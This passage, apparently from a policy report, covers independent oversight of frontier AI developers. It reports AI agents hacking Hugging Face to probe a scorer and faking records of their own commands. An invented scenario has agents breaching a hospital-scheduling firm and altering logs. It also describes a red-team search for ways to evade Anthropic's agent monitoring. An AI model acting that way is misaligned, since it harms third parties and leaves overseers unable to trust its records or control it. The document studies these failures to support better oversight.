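Working on site can also reassure the developer, because sensitive material stays on its own machines. Developers have some reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, although the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

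### Three weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic uses AI agents in its own work and uses software to monitor them for misbehaviour. In March, METR's David Rein spent three weeks looking for ways an agent could evade some of this monitoring. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout, according to METR (2026).

Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. A bug had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. He also found reliable ways to mislead the monitoring software, and suspected that between 5 and 20 basic flaws remained. He expected the system to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less confident that it would catch any particular attack.

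The agents themselves seemed unable to exploit these weaknesses. Rein showed them 32 ideas for evading Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model scored 59%, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A human researcher scored about 90% on a sample of 12. But Rein said much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents not knowing how it worked, and a model trained on the company's code might know.

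An embedded evaluator can discover things the developer does not know. Anthropic could not have disclosed the bug because it had not noticed it, and nobody could have found the unmonitored agents through an interface.

METR reports no case in which Anthropic refused access. The main limits were time and scope, since one person examined part of one company's defences. Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report. Some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version, and the others did not see the report. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published more detailed findings in May.

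### Six days at OpenAI

For the second assessment, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of them: whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

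The parties reached their agreement on 29 July, and the investigators arrived that evening, planning to stay two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. In total, they spent six days there, obtained about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

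The investigators found that many of the agents were working on tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some records of their own commands. The investigators could establish this only because they had the agents' unedited reasoning and could compare it across hundreds of transcripts.

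The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for each dataset. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct exactly when every action happened, so the investigators estimated the times themselves.

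The agreement excluded other important subjects, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Shortly before, METR had proposed that a thorough investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Many transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and that METR could not rule out that the model had lied. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators therefore relied on OpenAI for their data and for the model and computing they used to analyse it.

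### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven things that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. Each choice affects a different part of what outsiders cannot see.

| Choice | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Gap it narrows | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can do, and model alignment | How the company uses and controls models internally | Subjects outside the agreed scope |
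| Information | The systems, staff and records open to a comparable employee | Internal test results, incident logs and unwritten practices | Events that nobody recorded |
| Duration | Continuous | Changes between releases | Activity that too few evaluators have time to check |
| Timing | Extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes | What happened, and why | Incidents that the company misses or keeps quiet about |
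| Terms | Access, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | Information that a company might refuse once a review turns awkward | Everything at developers that will not sign |
| Disclosure | Detailed public reports at least quarterly | What the public and officials know | Redacted evidence |
| Escalation | To a named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government | What the company's leaders know | Whether they act |

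Government testers would probably gain the most from access to training records. Developers save intermediate versions of a model as they train it, and embedded evaluators could test these as well as the finished one. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. A tester with only the final model could have measured the final rate but would not have known that it had risen during training. Intermediate versions may also show bad behaviour that the model later learns to conceal.

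Interviews can reveal unwritten practices, and evaluators can compare what staff tell them with what they see for themselves. But some employees will censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Even full employee access may not be enough at a company whose teams do not know what other teams have seen, as at OpenAI before the July attack.

A developer that chooses when evaluators visit may invite them only when it expects a good report. Unannounced visits would show evaluators ordinary working conditions, but they are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. A permanent team avoids both problems but may grow too close to the people it works beside. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the team's colleagues outside the company review its findings.

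### What companies have promised and done

After the OpenAI investigation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He promised a review team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

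On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. This met part of Altman's promise. In the autumn METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but by early November it had not announced a permanent team at either company. Anthropic could be arranging one with a different organisation.

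The White House accord of 29 September is a separate and vaguer promise of internal controls, external auditors and board committees. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six participating companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not taking part. According to the text, as reported by Rugaber and colleagues, it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

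The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force on AI, which adopted its charter in October, agreed on the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

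None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to say whether the companies will comply. They may hire their auditors a month before they have any standards to audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees could therefore hold their first meetings with no audit to discuss. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

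Companies have a mixed record on earlier promises of this kind. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments they made in 2023, based on their public disclosures. Scores varied widely, with OpenAI's the highest at 83%. A company that kept a promise without disclosing it could still have scored badly, and outsiders will face the same difficulty in judging the new accord.

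### How much should an audit assure?

The word "auditor" in the accord could mean anyone from a person who reads a company's policies to a team that tests its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make such differences clear. At the first and lowest level, which the paper equates with the best practice of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

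At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible. The OpenAI investigation shows why, because the company told the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had, but they could not search its infrastructure to make sure. They had deeper access than the lowest level implies, but the scope of their work fell short of the second level because they studied one incident and were not allowed to judge the company's safeguards.

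Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would be a nonprofit with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models and stand to gain if auditing expands, but the nonprofit would scrutinise those organisations too.

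### Inspectors who live with the plant

American nuclear plants show how embedded evaluators can work when they have legal powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, stations at least two resident inspectors at each one. The commission chooses them, and the plant cannot turn them away. Section 50.70 of the commission's regulations requires the plant to provide office space and to give inspectors immediate access equal to a regular employee's. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. If inspectors find a serious problem, the commission can fine the plant or order it to shut down.

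The commission also limits inspectors' ties to the industry by rotating them between plants and barring them from owning shares in the companies it licenses. Plant owners pay for inspection through fees the commission charges, but they cannot pick a more lenient inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. A company's power to choose and dismiss its evaluator probably threatens the evaluator's independence more than industry money does.

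Rotating evaluators would be harder in AI. The commission can move an inspector to any of dozens of plants, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few people are qualified to assess them. Nuclear inspectors can also check a plant against its licence and detailed technical rules. AI evaluators often have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate, and they would still have to do so if a law gave them the same right of entry.

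### Who can send the evaluator home?

Examiners at the New York Fed held back even though the law guaranteed their access to Goldman Sachs. Embedded AI evaluators have no public authority and need the company's permission to be there, so they have more reason to hold back.

In its report on OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 unedited excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

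But METR published serious findings about both companies, and it says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report notes. Embedded evaluators can also tell the public what they found, which bank examiners generally can't. Since publication is the evaluators' only real sanction, the terms on redaction matter more than any others.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should have the final say over their reports. The developer could correct errors and remove sensitive details, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether any cut affected their conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits. They appear workable, since the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report let METR publish it without their approval. However, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

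A clause letting developers withdraw before publication would undo much of this. It might persuade more companies to take part, but they could then suppress the most damaging reports. If evaluators could still announce that they had been there, and when, a missing report would at least raise suspicion, just as Grossman expects buyers to be suspicious when a seller stays silent.

Agreeing on terms in advance would also help. OpenAI's investigators had to settle theirs during a crisis. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for an accommodating auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

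An evaluator with outside funding does not need the company's fees. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. Most auditors hired under the accord will presumably be paid by the companies they audit, so they need independent funding more urgently than METR does. But even a well-funded evaluator can work inside a company only if the company invites it.

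The remaining safeguard is to let evaluators take a serious, unresolved finding to the government. Charnock and colleagues recommend this as a later step, because the possibility of being reported might deter companies from volunteering. Public bodies would also have to keep the tasks that private evaluators cannot do, such as judging a finding against secret intelligence or dealing with a developer that refuses to let evaluators in. CAISI cannot order a developer to fix anything, so it could only pass an evaluator's warning to officials with other powers, who might not use them.

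## Should governments supervise AI developers as they supervise banks?

Embedded evaluators can stay at a developer only while the developer wants them there. A law could give public officials a right of entry, like the one bank examiners have. Peter Wills argues for such a law in a 2025 article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*.

### Information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of the article for the research organisation GovAI, Wills says that supervision combines two powers. Officials can obtain private information without first opening an investigation, for instance by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and questioning staff at any level. They can then use their own judgement about how to respond, from offering informal advice to delaying a product.

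Wills proposes that the law forbid developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and would ask for more when something worried them. At first they would mainly pass good practice from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

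Wills prefers discretion mainly on the grounds that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. California's SB 53 supports this, since its definition of a reportable incident was only seven months old when a state official said the Hugging Face attack did not meet it. Legislators can widen the definition, but the next incident may not fit the new one either. A supervisor could have asked OpenAI for a full account of the attack without first deciding how to classify it.

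Supervisors' judgments can also become outdated, however. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept its rating at satisfactory after the evidence no longer supported it, and no rule forced them to reconsider. A fixed rule can at least set a deadline for reviewing a judgment.

Wills would have governments supervise an industry only if it meets three conditions: no other kind of regulation could do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The first is the hardest to establish for AI. Better reporting laws might close some of the gaps that the Hugging Face incident exposed, and American states have only just begun to try them. But a reporting law cannot easily cover facts that neither the legislators nor the company thought to look for, and these included some of the most important facts in that incident.

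Two Wharton School professors also consider bank supervision the best model for overseeing the leading AI developers. Writing in the Wall Street Journal on 18 May 2026, Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) call banks "too complex to govern through legislated rules alone", too important to leave to the market and too changeable for one-time approval, according to *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes them at length. Industry fees could pay for the AI supervisor, the Senate would confirm its leaders, and the president could remove them. Its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics.

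### Attention between releases

Most government testing happens around a model's release, but a developer may use the model internally for months before then. The risks may be greatest in that period, especially if the model is helping to build its successor or someone steals it. This is the main argument for continuous supervision, in which officials receive information all the time and can look more closely whenever they need to.

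The largest American banks send supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors also meet the banks' managers regularly and occasionally investigate one subject in depth. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly receive a developer's monitoring alerts as they arise, meet the developer's security staff every week and spend a month examining how the developer controls the AI agents it uses internally.

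Supporters also want each developer to have a dedicated team of supervisors who get to know it well. A company can learn to meet the requirements of a standard report while ignoring its purpose, but questions from someone who knows how its systems work are harder to prepare for. The teams could work from their own offices, as British bank supervisors mostly do.

Dedicated teams are expensive, but governments would need only a few because there are few frontier developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Teams of 20 at six AI developers would need 120 people. At $250,000 per person, they would cost $30 million a year, three times the American testing centre's budget. If fees covered this, each developer would pay about $5 million a year, which is small for companies of their size.

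### Other ways to oversee developers

The Trump administration prefers voluntary partnership. The Hoover Institution describes the administration's approach as a "light touch" that puts innovation and American competitiveness first. Supporters argue that compulsory review would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, and that companies will tell a partner things they would not tell an inspector. The arrangement has produced quick fixes to security flaws, but a developer can still refuse access or keep an internal model out of the tests.

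Supporters of public disclosure think it is too early for governments to tell developers how to build their models. They would require the largest companies to publish how they assess and manage serious risks, and exempt small ones. Customers, researchers and journalists could then judge the disclosures, and officials would need little discretion. This approach works reasonably well for a company's policies, but badly for problems the company has not noticed and for effective jailbreaks and unfixed software flaws, which it should not publish.

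American debate has mostly been between regulating AI models and regulating their uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should instead cover the large companies that develop it. This would ease the circular problem that Kwon and Casper found, in which officials need facts about an internal model to show that the law applies to it, because a law that covered companies based on their size or research spending would apply before anyone knew what their models could do.

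Ball and Ramakrishnan's position is compatible with supervision, since a bank examiner's authority also covers the whole bank, not just particular loans. Their position does not specify what officials should be able to demand, so a government could combine it with either disclosure duties or examination.

A fourth group would give much of the work to an industry-funded body. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a self-regulatory organisation under a government agency. Every member company would sit on its board alongside independent directors, and it could pay market wages because government salary limits would not apply. According to Ojha's *Please Look Up*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded but independently governed standards body. He modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a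 private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government office can, but with only five or six large members, each would have a lot of influence over the people examining it.

### What existing laws let officials learn

Several laws already require developers to report to officials. Only the European Union's AI Act also gives officials strong powers to check what developers tell them.

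| Law | What developers must provide, or officials may demand | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, private summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, a published framework, private summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
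| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to California's and New York's | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315's audit rule | A yearly independent audit of each large developer | From 2028 |
| EU AI Act: developers' duties | Notice of a powerful model, technical documents on request, risk assessments and serious incident reports | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: enforcement powers | Documents, access to models, changes or withdrawal, and fines | 2 August 2026 |

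California normally requires summaries of internal risk every three months, but a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities, which gives officials a source of information besides the company's management. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the likely cost of delaying a major release.

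New York has put its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks, in charge of administering its AI law, the RAISE Act. The department has long experience examining companies, but the act does not let it examine AI developers as it would banks. Illinois comes closer to requiring an examination, though its auditors will be private and will not start until 2028.

The EU's law goes further. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the computing threshold for "systemic risk". Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can ask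 for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses information or access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. Even with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine would be $120 million, enough to outweigh a delay that cost the developer $50 million. The Commission may, however, impose far less than the maximum.

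A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model they put on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, notes that the Commission intends to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". This approach resembles the tit-for-tat that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

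The Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has formally used them against any developer. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI, although California did not consider it reportable.

Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU was debatable. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers events such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission also includes cybersecurity breaches, but its reading is not binding. LawAI finds that reading persuasive because incident reports are meant to narrow the gap between what developers know and what government knows, but another company's lawyers might disagree.

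### An incident in January 2027

An invented example shows what these laws would produce. A large American developer has signed the EU's code. On Monday 4 January 2027, AI agents running on one of its unreleased models are working on the company's own software. They hack into a firm that runs hospital appointment systems and alter their own logs to hide this. Some hospitals postpone appointments for two days, but nobody is hurt. The developer's staff notice an alert on 11 January and establish the same day that the agents were responsible.

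| Arrangement | First report due | Why it might not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409 | No published deadline | Neither contains a known duty to report incidents |
| New York | 14 January | The incident may not meet the definition |
| EU Code of Practice | 16 January | The Act may not cover an unreleased model |
| California | 26 January | The incident may not meet the definition |

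Since nobody was hurt, the American states would all require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The altered logs are good evidence of deception, and the agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not apply. But California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer could argue in good faith that two days of postponed appointments did not make such a catastrophe more likely.

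If the developer did report the incident, California would receive the date, the reason it qualified, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If the developer decided the incident did not qualify, California might learn of it from the next summary of the company's assessments of internal risks, but the law does not require those summaries to list every incident. An auditor in Illinois might find the January records, but not before 2028.

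In Europe, the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It is harder to tell whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack does not settle this, since one of the models was apparently already on sale.

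If a patient had died because the agents were out of control, the incident would clearly be reportable in all three states. The deadline would still be 14 January in New York and 26 January in California, but California would require a report within 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of further death or serious injury. The laws therefore work best after someone has been hurt, although a report of a near miss might have given officials a chance to prevent the injury.

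Every deadline in the table also depends on the company noticing. If staff had overlooked the alert until March, New York would have had no right to a report in January. Officials with continuous access might have seen the alert on 4 January, but only if they had arranged to receive such alerts and were reading them. Their access would probably have helped more after 11 January, when they could have read the logs, questioned the engineers and told the developer to stop using the model until it understood what had gone wrong.

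### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

Federal politicians could still override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tried to do this, and in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to adopt a single national standard, according to the Hoover Institution. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration needs help from Congress or the courts.

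In June a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. ArcaMax reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also have overridden state laws, but in exchange would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

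On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make reviews of advanced models mandatory (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and his office said that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The objection doesn't show how the bill would have fared in a vote. Warner said he would keep trying.

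Mandatory testing would not necessarily help with an incident like the one in the example. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes an earlier Warner bill, from July, that would have required the government to test frontier models before deployment but left incident reporting voluntary. If the tests covered only planned releases, officials could have learned a lot about a product without learning anything about a model used only inside the company.

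By November, New York had opened its register of developers, and none of these proposals had displaced the state laws. A federal override could leave officials knowing less, depending on what replaced the state duties. The Senate draft might have given them stronger powers, but an override without federal reporting duties would remove most of what American officials can now require.

### What a supervisor could withhold

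A bank needs a charter to operate and deposit insurance to attract customers, and the government controls both. Examiners can therefore threaten to have them withdrawn, and the public has a reason to examine banks because the insurance fund pays when one fails. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe supervision as a way for the government and banks to manage financial risk together, in which the government cannot give up control of the risk that remains. AI developers have no comparable insurance, so critics can fairly ask what developers owe the government.

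The reason to supervise AI developers is probably that their mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, rather than that they owe the government for favours received. Governments already license aircraft and nuclear plants for much the same reason. Some proposals would still offer developers a bargain, protecting them from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models if they accepted oversight by government-approved private bodies. This might attract companies, but it would weaken the pressure that lawsuits now put on them.

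A legislature could create the missing threat by requiring developers to hold a licence, as Wills proposes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could also make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. It concedes that a developer can withdraw from a contract when much is at stake, and concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems needs legislation.

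Taking away an AI licence would still be harder than closing a bank. When a bank fails, the FDIC can protect its depositors and usually sells much of the business to another bank within days. No agency has a similar procedure for moving millions of users and businesses off an AI model. A supervisor would need smaller sanctions that it could use more often, such as restricting one internal use of a model or delaying one release.

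National borders also weaken supervision. *Who Can Say No?* notes that a developer might move its work to another country, and that nobody can recall model weights once they have spread. American supervisors would have power over the leading American companies, but almost none over Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. This limits what supervision can achieve, but there is still a case for it because the most capable public models are American.

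### Few firms and few examiners

The small number of developers makes supervision affordable, but it also makes each company more important. Officials can close one of several thousand banks without much disruption, but a government may depend on a particular AI developer for defence work or cybersecurity. Supervisors would also have only five or six companies to compare when judging whether one was behaving unusually.

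*Who Can Say No?* adds that oversight has fixed costs, which the largest companies can most easily afford. A supervisor could reduce this problem by exempting small developers until their models reached the frontier. It would then have to decide quickly when a developer had reached that point, since a fast-growing one could outgrow light supervision, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

Staff would be harder to find than money. Wills thinks some experts would accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. That is plausible for a few dozen people, and the British institute has recruited from developers. But Collin Burns spent only four days at CAISI, so American recruits would reasonably want better protection than he had.

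Examiners would also need computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warned in September that only people with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold developers to account. A right to use the developer's computers would help, but examiners would then depend on the company they were examining. They would need at least some machines of their own for sensitive findings.

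### Discretion in political hands

There is a real risk that an administration would use a supervisor's discretion against a company it disliked. After Anthropic refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models, the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In June, the government imposed its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing the order.

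These episodes are a warning about supervision, but they also show that American officials already have the discretion to stop a released model. They have no regular examinations to help them judge when they should. A supervision law could require officials to put such an order in writing, give the evidence for it and defend it before a judge. Companies would have more protection than Anthropic had in June.

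Supervision would also give politicians routine access to a developer's internal records, which they do not have now. A hostile administration could search them for something embarrassing or demand so much material that the company could hardly work. Conti-Brown and Werbach's proposal gives limited protection against this, because the president could remove the supervisor's leaders and choose their successors. Fixed terms and a duty to tell Congress about any interference would help, but a determined president could still pressure the agency.

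The EU divides these powers differently. The Commission is more removed from politics in the companies' home countries, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. But European officials want to promote European AI companies, so American developers might suspect bias there too.

### Candour and secrets

Companies might also tell a supervisor less than they would tell a partner. But gentle enforcement can preserve much of their candour, as it did in the nursing homes Braithwaite studied.

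Secrecy helps keep companies candid with supervisors, but it also leaves supervisors with more secrets to protect. *Experts Everywhere* argues that AI software is too important to share with a government that has often lost secrets to Chinese hackers and leaks by its own employees. It also points to Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, three banks that collapsed in 2023 despite supervision. The collapses show that supervision can fail, but the studies that compare closely supervised banks with similar, less closely supervised ones find that supervision reduces risk.

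The security worry is more serious, and Wills agrees that supervisors would become a target. Foreign intelligence services would have a very strong motive to break into an agency that held the weights of every American frontier model. But supervisors seldom need their own copies of the weights. They could test models and read training records on the developer's premises, as METR's investigators did with OpenAI's transcripts, and take away only their findings. The developer would still control the machines, so the law would have to let examiners search them directly instead of asking staff for one dataset at a time.
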